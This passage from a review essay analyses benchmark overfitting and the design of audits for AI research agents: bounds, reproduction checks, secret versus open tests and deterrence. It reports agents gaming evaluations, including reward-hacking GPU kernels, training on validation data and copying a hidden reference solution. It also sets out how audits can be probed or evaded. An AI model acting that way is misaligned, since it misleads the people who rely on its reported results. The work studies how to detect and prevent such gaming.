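Test data may also wear out slowly because models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often the two agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong. On average they agreed on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If a test set happens to contain too many easy images, it raises the scores of similar models equally, so their order stays the same. On 50,000 images, the difference in accuracy between two models that disagree on 15% of them has a standard error of about 0.17 points. If they disagreed on 38%, as they would with independent mistakes, it would be 0.28 points.

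Similarity also lets researchers safely test more models. An ordinary calculation allows about 257,000 models on the ImageNet test set if every score must be within 1 point of the truth with 95% confidence. Mania and colleagues show that similarity raises this number about fourfold. However, both figures hold only if researchers choose the models in advance. In an adaptive search, each one-bit answer doubles the number of models the agent could reach, so a fourfold increase allows only two more answers. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can help much more if every model the search could reach resembles one in a small group, but they don't show that real searches meet this condition.

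Feldman and Hardt proved that having many categories makes attacks harder. They also tried to overfit ImageNet, using a good model's predictions to narrow each image to a few likely categories. Their best attack gained about 3 points after 5,000 queries. A majority vote with the same number of queries on 50,000 yes-or-no items would gain about 10 points.

The most general explanation is that the recipe for training a network can be very short, even if the network has millions of parameters. If the recipe takes k bits to write down, the same counting argument as before limits overfitting to roughly √(k/n) on n test items.

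The length of a recipe depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. This referee understands "momentum 0.9", because the technique is older than ImageNet. Batch normalization needs a full explanation, because it came later and may have become popular partly by scoring well on ImageNet's test set. A referee who already knew about it would have indirect knowledge of the test images.

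Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for well-known ImageNet networks. For ResNet-152 they needed between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the referee already knew AlexNet. The network's error on the 50,000 test images is 4.5%, counting an answer as correct if the right category is among its top five guesses. These description lengths imply a true error of at most 7.4% to 9.5%. Years of reuse can therefore have made the measured error too low by at most 3 to 5 percentage points, and probably by less.

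### Explorers and reproducers

Nobody could run the sleeping-referee experiment on human researchers, because they can't forget what they learned from a test set. An AI agent can start again with no memory of earlier work, and Bertran, Roth and Wu used this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to test whether the strategies research agents find have short descriptions.

Copies of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, played three roles. An explorer improved a training program over many rounds, seeing the program's exact validation score in each one. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a compressor read the explorer's logs and code and summarized the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reproducer then implemented the strategy using only this summary, the training data and some basic code. It never saw the explorer's program or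 any validation data, and it wasn't allowed to tune anything.

The eight tasks were varied. They included predicting income from census records, judging the sentiment of text, classifying photographs, generating images and modeling language.

There were 41 checkpoints, each marking a new best score by an explorer. With 32-token prompts, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of them. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Prompts of 64 tokens did no better. The explorers showed no overfitting even on the census and sentiment tasks, which had yes-or-no labels, so a large number of categories can't fully explain the lack of overfitting.

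The prompts packed many settings into few tokens. One for CIFAR-10 listed a small network's layer sizes, dropout rate, learning rate and batch size, and specified no data augmentation. In the language-modeling task, an explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, yet a 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce its result. An 8-token prompt left out the batch size and two other settings, and performance dropped sharply.

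Bertran, Roth and Wu left the prompt blank on six of the tasks to test whether the reproducers could produce the best strategy without being given it. The reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first version and never reached its later results. The short prompts therefore carried information about what the explorer had found.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^160 possible 32-token prompts, and the counting bound then allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 validation items and 6 points on 50,000. Most of those prompts would be nonsense, so the true information content of a prompt is probably much smaller, but nobody has measured it yet. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

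In the one-bit feedback experiment, the researchers instead limited the information going into the search. Over three runs per task, this limit did not lower the explorers' holdout performance. On the five classification tasks, their validation and holdout accuracies differed by at most 1.9 points. This is probably because useful strategies differ widely in score, so an agent can choose between them without knowing the exact scores.

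### Deliberate overfitting

A theory that explains why overfitting is absent should also predict when overfitting occurs. If an agent improves its score by fitting particular validation examples, a fresh agent that never sees those examples shouldn't be able to reproduce the improvement from a short prompt.

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this in the runs where they provoked overfitting with aggressive instructions and direct access to the validation examples. For five of the eight tasks, they also used smaller validation sets, cutting the one for CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images to 200.

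The explorers soon began to train on the validation data. Their validation scores kept rising while their holdout scores stalled or fell. These runs produced the 38 overfitted checkpoints among the 102 in total. The researchers then gave reproducers prompts of up to 128 tokens. They counted a reproduction as failed if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

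| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

Failed reproduction flagged every overfitted checkpoint and raised six false alarms. Some of those six may have been milder overfitting, because a checkpoint counted as honest if the gap between its validation and holdout results was no more than 10%.

However, the overfitting in this test came from training on the validation examples, which is the easiest kind to detect because the reproducer doesn't have those examples. The 102 checkpoints also came from a small number of runs, so they provide less evidence than 102 independent cases would.

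### Reproduction as an audit check

An auditor could turn this experiment into a check on any claimed improvement:

1. Before the research begins, the auditor fixes a token limit, an allowed number of attempts and the largest acceptable gap.
2. When the agent reports a result, a separate program summarizes its strategy within the token limit.
3. A fresh agent implements the summary, using only the training data.
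4. The auditor scores the new model on the same validation data. If it falls too far below the claimed result, the claim fails.

This check requires no new test data, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the agent cheated. Its main drawback is that each claim requires at least one extra training run.

The check works better as a warning than as proof of overfitting. If 1% of a laboratory's claims involved blatant overfitting and the experiment's error rates held, the check would flag all 10 bad claims out of 1,000, along with about 93 good ones. The laboratory would then have to examine the flagged claims another way, such as on fresh data. Some of the good ones might be discoveries too complicated to fit into 128 tokens.

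The 5% margin is also too wide to check most late improvements. At 90% accuracy it allows a difference of 4.5 points, while the disputed gain may be half a point. An auditor could narrow the margin by averaging several reproductions, but some lucky results would still pass. If an agent tried a thousand random seeds and reported the best, the summary could include that seed in a few tokens, and the reproducer could get the same score on the same validation data. To prevent this, the auditor would have to ban seeds from the summary and reproduce the result with new ones. A trick that recognizes the test conditions can also be described briefly.

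### Selection among agents and pretraining

In these experiments, models were selected but agents were not. Every explorer started as a fresh copy of the same language model, and nobody kept or discarded explorers based on how their results did in an audit. The benchmark and Kaggle studies covered human researchers, who may also differ from agents that a laboratory has selected over many generations.

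Such selection could favor agents that exploit the validation data. The deliberate test shows that an ordinary language model can already do this when its instructions and access allow it. Because the researchers changed both together, the test doesn't show whether an agent with a strong incentive but no direct access would find subtler ways to overfit.

Another weakness is that Claude Opus may have been pretrained on some of the test data. CIFAR-10, ImageNet and several of the other datasets were public long before it was trained. For most tasks, Bertran, Roth and Wu made the validation set and the holdout by randomly splitting one existing pool of test data. If the model had memorized data from across the pool, both scores might be too high by the same amount, and comparing them would not reveal the memorization.

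The reproducer also fails the sleeping-referee condition. It can draw on techniques that people invented after these benchmarks appeared and that may have spread because they scored well on them. A reader unfamiliar with those techniques would need a prompt longer than 32 tokens. The experiment can therefore show that an explorer added little overfitting of its own, but not that the field as a whole avoided overfitting.

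The simulated gene-expression task largely avoids both problems because the researchers generated its data themselves. The reproducers succeeded at all four checkpoints on this task, which is reassuring, but it is only one artificial dataset.

### Small test sets

The evidence for slow wear comes mostly from test sets with thousands of items. Many agents improve themselves on far fewer, because each item can require a long and expensive run. Hu and Tang (2026) studied self-improvement with few items in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The winner's curse is another name for the inflation of a top score by luck.

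In their main experiment, language models from the Qwen family rewrote the instructions for a task, such as sorting questions by type or solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the loop scored four rewrites on a fixed selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. The researchers used 600 other items to measure the true effect.

With 16 items in the selection set, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high on average, depending on the model and task. With 256 items it was 1 to 5 points too high. On one task, sorting banking questions, the loops with 16 items reported a gain of 12.5 points when the instructions had become 0.6 points worse.

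Established tools had the same problem. GEPA is a program that improves prompts by having a language model study their failures. It started from its own best prompts, used 16 validation items and reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Such errors don't require much leakage. A score near 50% on 16 items has a standard error of 12.5 points, so keeping a few lucky results is enough to produce them. The forest-cover experiment by Sun and colleagues extends the comparison to larger sets.

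| Experiment | Items used for selection | Largest standard error of one score | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting instructions | 16 | 12.5 points | 13 to 20 points |
| Rewriting instructions | 256 | 3.1 points | 1 to 5 points |
| Forest-cover classifier | 2,000 | 1.1 points | 0.43 points |
| Forest-cover classifier | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.15 points |

The tasks and measures differ, so the table shows only a rough trend. But it suggests that the optimistic and pessimistic studies are compatible, since loops that keep whatever scores best can be badly misleading on 16 items and almost harmless on 10,000.

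Data-science agents fall somewhere in between. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers picked each agent's final Kaggle submission by test score instead of validation score. The share of contests in which the agents won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. That increase overstates the harm from poor validation scores, because picking by test score also rewards luck on the test items.

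Hu and Tang found that stricter acceptance rules didn't solve the problem. On the question-sorting task, an ordinary significance test reduced the loops' real improvement by about 7 to 12 points, because small selection sets rarely provide enough evidence to accept a good change. A larger selection set raised the real gains on that task but not on mathematics.

A small audit worked better for reporting progress. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, still about as large as many of the gains. An auditor would need several hundred unused items to confirm an improvement of a few points.

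## The case for secret and randomized audit steps

The evidence that test data lose reliability slowly with reuse comes from people and agents who were trying to build better models. It doesn't cover programs that detect a published test, like those in Gallego's experiments that branched on the tested settings. Advocates of secret and randomized checks want to make tests unpredictable so that an agent can't write a special case for them.

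An auditor can hide four parts of an audit or draw them by chance.

| Part of the audit | Example | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | New questions for every claim | Look up the answers |
| Choice of checks | Five checks drawn from a list of twenty | Prepare only for the checks that will run |
| Timing | Inspections on random days | Behave well only on inspection days |
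| Choice of claims | Full re-execution of one claim in ten | Tell which claims are safe to fake |

An agent can gradually learn a secret list of checks because the list is fixed. If the auditor instead draws the checks at random after the agent has submitted its work, the agent can't know in advance which ones will be drawn, even if it knows the odds.

*Relic* (2026) proposes that auditors may keep test cases secret but must publish every requirement they test. If the public specification asks for support of JSON and CSV files, a new JSON file is a fair hidden test. A test that also demands YAML support adds an unpublished requirement, so failing it doesn't mean that the program failed its task. Similarly, an auditor could hide which seeds it will rerun but would have to publish the requirement that results hold across seeds.

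*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) makes its method public and keeps only the test cases secret. A public program generates these cases instead of drawing them from a stored set. It takes a published case, uses a private random seed to redraw values such as the weather or the location of a fault, and keeps the new case only if a reference solver can still solve it. Anyone can inspect how the program generates cases, which partly answers the objection that outsiders can't check a secret audit. Gallego's theorem on named test conditions suggests that this approach works best if the program can produce a huge number of cases, all about equally likely.

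### Signed gains on a sealed audit

A sealed audit is one whose test items the agent can neither see nor choose. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, ask how far an agent's total credit on such an audit can exceed its real improvement. They measure a model θ by its average loss E(θ) over a fixed distribution of test items, where a lower loss is better. In round t, the agent's credit is the change in loss:

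r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

The credit is signed, so a round that makes the model worse counts against the agent. When the auditor adds up T rounds, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends remain:

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = E(θ_0) − E(θ_T)

Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.7, back up to 1.9 and then down to 1.6. The credits are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, which add up to the true improvement of 0.4.

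An auditor who counts only the gains would record 0.6. Mittal and Gupta call this clipping, because the auditor counts every worsening as zero. Under clipping, an agent could alternate forever between the versions with losses of 1.7 and 1.9, earning another 0.2 each time it returned to the better one. When Mittal and Gupta tested a cycle of this kind, the clipped credit reached 1.42 while the signed credit was −0.07.

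Clipping is a danger for agents that keep learning and can forget old skills while reporting only new ones. A loop that reverts every failed change avoids this problem because its current version never gets worse on the audit data.

A real audit has a finite panel of n items, so each measured loss contains some error. If the error is at most Δ for every model the agent could reach, the total credit exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ. The errors for the models in between cancel, leaving at most Δ from the first model and Δ from the last. The counting bound for pass-or-fail audits, multiplied by the largest possible loss, also gives Δ here. For 1,000 models, 10,000 items, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, Δ is at most 2.3 points, so the total credit is at most 4.6 points too high.

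This bound doesn't depend directly on the number of rounds, but leakage still affects it, because the count has to include every model the agent might have built in response to different answers.

The errors also cancel only if every round uses the same panel. With a new panel each round, the intermediate errors don't cancel, and a loop that keeps lucky results can accumulate up to 2Δ of error per round. Fresh data stop the leakage but don't make the sum of the reported gains reliable. To measure total progress, an auditor should compare the first and last versions directly on unused items, as Hu and Tang did.

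Letting the agent choose its own test items does much more damage. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, the measured credit was about 29 or 30 on data the agent had selected, while the sealed audit showed an improvement of about 0.7.

### The attack on a reused panel

Mittal and Gupta also attacked a sealed panel through its released scores. Their tasks were grid puzzles modelled on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, and the attack used a reduced version with a single grid cell. The attacker could ask 8,000 questions about a panel of 200 items and adapt each question to the earlier answers. They counted the attack as successful if the apparent improvement on the panel and the improvement on fresh data differed by more than the theorem's limit of 2Δ, which was 1.64.

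| What the auditor released | False gain | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores on the same panel | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Scores on fresh subsamples | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A score released only once | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The first row is consistent with the theorem. The counting bound is 1.64 for 8,000 models fixed in advance, at 95% confidence and with a maximum loss of about 4.6. The attacker built its models from the answers, so it could have built any of far more than 8,000 models.

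In the second row, fresh subsamples kept the false gain below the limit, but it was still 42% as large as under naive reuse. The theory of subsampling can show how much protection to expect from it.

The zeros probably mean this attacker depended on very small changes in the score, which the other three methods hid. But the majority-vote attack can succeed even with coarsely rounded scores, so rounding isn't safe in general.

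The attack succeeded in every run on panels of up to 800 items and in none on panels of 3,200 or more. It also stayed below the limit on the full-sized puzzles, where the panel held far more information than 8,000 questions could extract. The experiment shows that a determined attacker can defeat a small panel, and it supports the view that large panels lose their reliability slowly with use.

### Selecting agents on hidden grades

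Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used hidden data to select whole agents. In the inner loop of their system, AIDE², a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm, and sees only a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the first one's code. The system grades each rewritten agent by running it on all the tasks with a fixed budget and averaging its solutions' scores on private data. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its grade is higher.

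One run lasted eight days and produced 100 candidates, including the starting agent. The system accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

The grades could reflect luck, because the system had used them for selection. So the researchers tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

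| Outside benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests, rating | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench: Kaggle contests, percentile | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| WeatherBench 2: gain in forecast skill | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| FML-Bench: improvement on research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four benchmarks. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, its lead over the human-built agent was small compared with the uncertainty.

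The researchers also looked for reward hacking, or gaming a score. They asked the agents to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and tested each kernel first in isolation and then in a real training program. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but, in training, either crashed or lost over half of that speedup.

The starting agent's kernels did this in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the final agent's in 32%, and the human-built agent's in 39%. None of the selection tasks involved kernels, so the system hadn't optimized for this result directly. The drop from 55% to 32% is about nine combinations, or roughly two standard errors if the combinations are independent. Crashes counted as hacking, so some of the improvement may come from more robust code.

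One run can't establish that hiding the grades reduced reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues didn't run a second version in which the inner agents could see their grades, so nobody knows whether reward hacking would have fallen anyway. The seven rewrites changed many things at once, including the search strategy and the agent's memory. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, but the researchers measured reward hacking along only one line of agents. An experiment that varies disclosure directly, as one on kernels has done, can separate these causes better.

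One of the changes does suggest how hidden grades could have helped. The final agent's instructions remind the language model that a private dataset will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. This reminder may have made the model more careful. If so, the benefit came from telling the model about the hidden test, and the same instruction might work without eight days of selection.

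The grades were also only partly secret. The inner agents never saw them, but the outer loop read the grades of all earlier candidates before proposing each new candidate. This exposed the selection data to up to 99 rounds of feedback, so the outside benchmarks are better evidence than the rise in the grade.

### When a private benchmark measures something else

Hiding test items can also change what a test measures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates this for whole benchmarks with a simulation of six AI companies that compete for 51 groups of users over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also includes funders, a regulator and the media. Each company's system has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, while users weight them according to their own needs. The researchers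 measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best matched it.

The study compared 13 benchmarks under several arrangements, from all public to all private. One mixed arrangement had eight public, three partly private and two private benchmarks. In the runs where language models made the companies' decisions, moving from all public to all private reduced the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on the three that tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

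This happened because, under the researchers' assumptions, a private test weights abilities slightly differently from the public one. Suppose a public clinical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning a weight of 0.35. A system that scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning gets 0.605 overall. If the private version weights the two abilities equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the system is no better for clinical users.

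When the researchers kept the public weights and changed only the reporting, the pattern disappeared. Each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of the runs, about as often as expected by chance. In runs where simple rules replaced the language models, the new weights explained at least 93% of the change, and the companies' abilities hardly changed.

In this simulation, secrecy by itself had little effect on what the companies built. The researchers didn't instruct any company to target the private tests, and they describe the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. The more useful lesson is that a private test breaks *Relic*'s rule against hidden requirements if it weights abilities differently from its public description. An auditor can avoid this by drawing public and private items from the same distribution.

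### How many audits deter gaming

Hiding which claims the auditor will examine is useful when a full audit costs too much to run on every claim. Re-executing a large experiment can take as much computing as the original. The auditor then relies on deterrence, and gaming stops paying when

p × L ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the auditor catches a faked claim, L is what the agent loses if caught, and G is what it gains by faking the claim instead of doing the work.

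Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, prove a version of this rule for people who can fake parts of an application. In their example, a loan applicant can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by inventing assets, which costs 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. An accepted applicant gains 1 and a caught one ends up at −1, so being caught leaves a faker 2 worse off than being accepted.

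If the lender catches 5% of fakes, the expected loss is 0.1, which is less than the saving of 0.4, so the applicant invents the assets. At 40%, the expected loss is 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant's choice changes at 20%, where the expected loss equals the saving.

For a research audit, p is the chance that the auditor examines a claim multiplied by the chance that the examination finds the fault. An auditor that finds only 30% of the faults in the claims it examines, like Dong's language model on general-purpose programs, would have to examine two thirds of all claims to bring p to 20%. If re-execution always found the fault, the auditor would need to re-execute only one claim in five.

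*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that if the penalty doubles, an auditor can halve the number of audits and keep the same deterrent effect. But harsh penalties also fall on honest agents when the auditor flags correct work, as Dong's auditor sometimes did. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers heavier penalties and fewer checks than a planner who takes that harm into account.

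Too few audits may achieve almost nothing. Das and colleagues study an auditor who commits to audit probabilities before the agents choose their reports. In one example, an honest low report earns 1, a high report earns 2, and an agent caught in a false high report loses 4. If the audit probability is p, lying earns 2 − 4p on average, which is better than honesty whenever p is below 25%. Once p rises above 25%, agents with low results switch from all lying to all telling the truth, and the auditor's payoff jumps from about 0.25 to almost 1.9.

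Suppose 1,000 agents make claims and half of them really have high results. If everyone claims a high result, the auditor needs more than 250 audits to pass the 25% threshold. If the agents are honest, only 500 claim high results and about 125 audits are enough. The auditor therefore needs capacity for about twice as many audits as it normally runs. With a budget of 200 audits, every agent could claim a high result and those who lied would still benefit.

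### Agents that plan and agents that selection shapes

These calculations assume an agent that understands the policy and wants to avoid the penalty. Such an agent can stay honest without ever being audited. When blind selection shapes the agents instead, the threat of an audit has no effect, and only audits that take place can change which agents survive.

If gaming adds G to the score of each claim, and a fake is caught with probability p and penalized by L, gaming changes the average score by G − pL. A laboratory that selects agents by their average score over a very large number of claims will therefore favor honest agents when pL > G, the same condition that deters a planner. With few claims, however, the top-scoring agents are likely to be gamers that have not yet been caught.

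A hypothetical laboratory has 50 agents, 25 of which inflate their results. The audit catches 10% of inflated claims, and the laboratory removes every agent it catches. After one claim each, 22 or 23 of the 25 remain. After 20 claims each, about three remain, and their inflated scores probably put them at the top of the ranking. The chance that all 25 are gone reaches roughly seven in eight only after about 50 claims each.

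Copying agents between audits can undo this progress. If gamers leave 1.2 copies for every copy an honest agent leaves, removing 10% of them in each round still lets their numbers grow by 8% per round relative to the honest agents. The auditor would have to catch at least a sixth of them in each round to stop the growth. A detection rate that would deter a planner may therefore be too low if a laboratory copies its best scorers quickly.

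Research agents built on language models can combine both cases. Selection may favor a prompt that mentions a hidden test, as in the final AIDE² agent, and the model that reads the prompt may then take the test into account. Deterrence could work on the model even though the selection process has no foresight.

### Blind spots in announced coverage

An agent can exploit random checks if it knows that some are much less likely than others. The loan applicant in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example can also fake income, at a cost of 0.3. If the lender raises the detection rate for invented assets to 40% but leaves the rate for income at 5%, faking income costs 0.4 including the risk. That is still less than the 0.6 for the credential, so the applicant fakes income instead of inventing assets.

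*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies the same problem for an auditor who divides limited attention among several harms. The auditor announces the division, and a developer then puts more effort into reducing the harms the auditor watches closely.

In one example, three harms start at a level of 1, but the first matters three times as much as each of the others. If the auditor covers all three equally, the developer reduces each to about 0.84. If the auditor devotes 60% of its follow-up work and most of its measurement precision to the first harm, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 and the other two only to 0.95.

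Whether this is an improvement depends on how the harms are weighted. The weighted total falls from 4.19 to 3.97, but the plain sum of the three harms rises from 2.51 to 2.59. Uneven coverage can therefore be the best policy for an auditor who knows which failures matter most. If the auditor is wrong about that, the same policy gives too little coverage to the failures that matter most. These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way.

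The same reasoning applies to a list of research checks. If an auditor reruns seeds for 60% of claims but looks for data leaks in only 5%, a planning agent has more reason to be careful about seeds than about leaks. The auditor should set each check's probability according to how much an agent could gain from the flaw that check detects, instead of running the easiest checks most often.

### Published inspection schedules

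The best evidence on predictable timing comes from air pollution monitoring. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied US monitoring stations that measured fine particles only once every six days. The Environmental Protection Agency published the calendar a year ahead. It used a regular cycle because a random schedule would have cost more to administer.

Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Around stations on the six-day schedule, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The drop on monitored days exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean.

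Several comparisons suggest that people were responding to the monitoring schedule. The gap did not appear around stations that measured every day, and it disappeared when a station on the six-day schedule closed. Cities were also 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less. This suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

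The study shows that known gaps in monitoring can change behavior, especially when the stakes are high. But it compares a published schedule with continuous monitoring, so it doesn't show how well a secret schedule would have worked. Keeping the dates secret also wouldn't help if the regulated party can switch off the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors and found signs of strategic shutdowns in clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

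*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates audits in which the choice of rounds to examine is secret. A company reports a measure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor examines four rounds drawn at random. If the company knows which four, it can report honestly in those, overstate the measure by 5 points in the other eight and never get caught. When the draw was private, the auditor caught both a company that always overstated and one that tried to guess the four rounds in all 30 runs.

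This result follows because there are 495 ways to choose four rounds from 12, and the guessing company escapes only if it picks exactly the right four. A company that overstates in just one round escapes two times in three, and one that does so in three rounds escapes about one time in four. Random timing is therefore good at stopping habitual gaming but much weaker against a single fake. For research agents, it is better suited to monitoring long runs and their logs than to checking one important claim.

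Surprise inspections also don't make up for a weak test. In the same simulation, some companies based their reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 points to 10. A 5-point overstatement then passed every inspection under all three fixed schedules, including the random one. With a minimum of 500 cases, the first inspection caught it.

### How secrets leak

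Sometimes the agent can read the secret. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a connection fault in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The finished repair and the hidden tests were in the agent's working environment. The agent ran the tests, compared its files with the finished repair and submitted an identical copy. The remedy is to run hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent can't access.

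An auditor's decisions can reveal which checks it uses, even if the list itself is well protected. Suppose an auditor secretly picks five of 20 possible checks and uses the same five every time. An agent can identify them by submitting 20 claims, each failing a different check but otherwise sound, and seeing which five are rejected.

Selection can produce agents that satisfy only the checks in use, even if no agent plans to. If different agents happen to skip different safeguards and a laboratory copies those that pass, the survivors will tend to satisfy the five checks in use but may neglect the other 15, since nothing penalizes them for doing so. Drawing five of the 20 checks at random for each claim prevents this, because every safeguard then has a one-in-four chance of being checked.

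Test items leak in a similar way. Sun and colleagues' theoretical agent needed only past promotion decisions, which reveal far less than detailed results do. If an auditor draws 100 items from a fixed pool of 1,000 for each audit and shows them to the agent afterwards, the agent will have seen about 88% of the pool after 20 audits. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* publishes only summary results for its hidden cases, because the result of each individual case would disclose an answer.

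Even summaries reveal something if the items stay the same, so the auditor has to limit the number of answers or replace the items. A generator can easily produce new items from a new seed. If the auditor draws a new seed for every claim after the agent submits its final program, earlier answers reveal nothing about the next set of items beyond what the public generator already shows.

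## The case for an open audit that others can repeat

Publishing a generator but hiding its seed is a step toward an open audit. Defenders of open audits would go further and publish the data, code, procedure and a record of every experiment the agent tried, so that anyone can repeat the audit and dispute its result.

Their main objection to secrecy is that audits contain mistakes too. If outsiders can't see the test items, they can't find the errors in them, and a researcher whose agent fails can't contest the verdict. For example, all but 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026, about a year and a half after announcing the benchmark, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the total.

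Public tests contain errors as well, but more people can look for them. Outside researchers corrected errors in GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math problems, and the ranking of leading models changed. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one.

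Secrecy also gives an advantage to those with access. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Rival developers had no such access, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI used it, though none of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems.

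Some designers of private tests accept that outsiders cannot check the results. *M-GATE* (2026) describes a language benchmark with private test sentences and acknowledges that independent researchers cannot rerun them to replicate a score.

The obvious weakness of an open audit is that agents can read it too. Its defenders reply that a good audit should be hard to pass dishonestly even for an agent that knows all of it. Cryptographers follow the same rule when they assume that an opponent knows everything about a cipher except the key. For research agents, the main ways to make cheating hard are complete logs, a fixed experiment budget, re-execution by a separate party and a final test on data that the agent could not have used in its search.

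### Logs and budgets

Without a log, readers can't tell whether a result came from one planned experiment or was the best of 200. Luck alone would raise the best of 200 results by about 2.7 standard errors on average. A budget fixed in advance prevents an agent from running experiments until it gets a lucky result.

Both measures fail if a laboratory runs many searches and publishes the log of only one. Cruz and Aji cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The study found that companies had tested up to 27 private variants of a model before making one public. So the budget has to cover the whole laboratory, which has to register it before the work begins.

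*SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of agents on experiments they cannot undo, shows how to make such a commitment checkable. Its researchers froze the sample size, statistical tests, prompts and code before the formal run. They also recorded a hash of each of the 167 files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The run could not start unless every hash matched. An audit then confirmed that every planned unit had exactly one record and that total spending matched the records of 21,134 model calls. The spending check makes it harder to hide extra runs, at least on the same account.

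### The forecast-combination study

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, combined a log, a budget and a late holdout in one study. The task was to merge 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into a single forecast. A simple average is hard to beat. An earlier paper had proposed dropping some forecasters and weighting the others almost equally, but it didn't explain how to choose the method's two settings without using future data. Shin asked an agent to find a rule for choosing those settings.

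The agent worked with four files. It could read the instructions and run the scoring program, but could edit only the script that produced the forecast. The fourth file was a log with a row for every version, including those that failed or crashed. The loop kept a version if it reduced the forecast error over 65 quarters between 2000 and 2016.

Shin ran three independent searches, each with a budget of about 200 experiments. A session already under way could exceed the budget, and the totals were 232, 228 and 201. Shin assembled the data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 only after the searches, then scored the final methods on them. In the table, the simple average has an error of 1, and lower is better.

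| Method | Search data, 2000–2016 | Holdout, 2017–2025 | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Agent, run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Agent, run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Strongest averaging rule from the earlier paper | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

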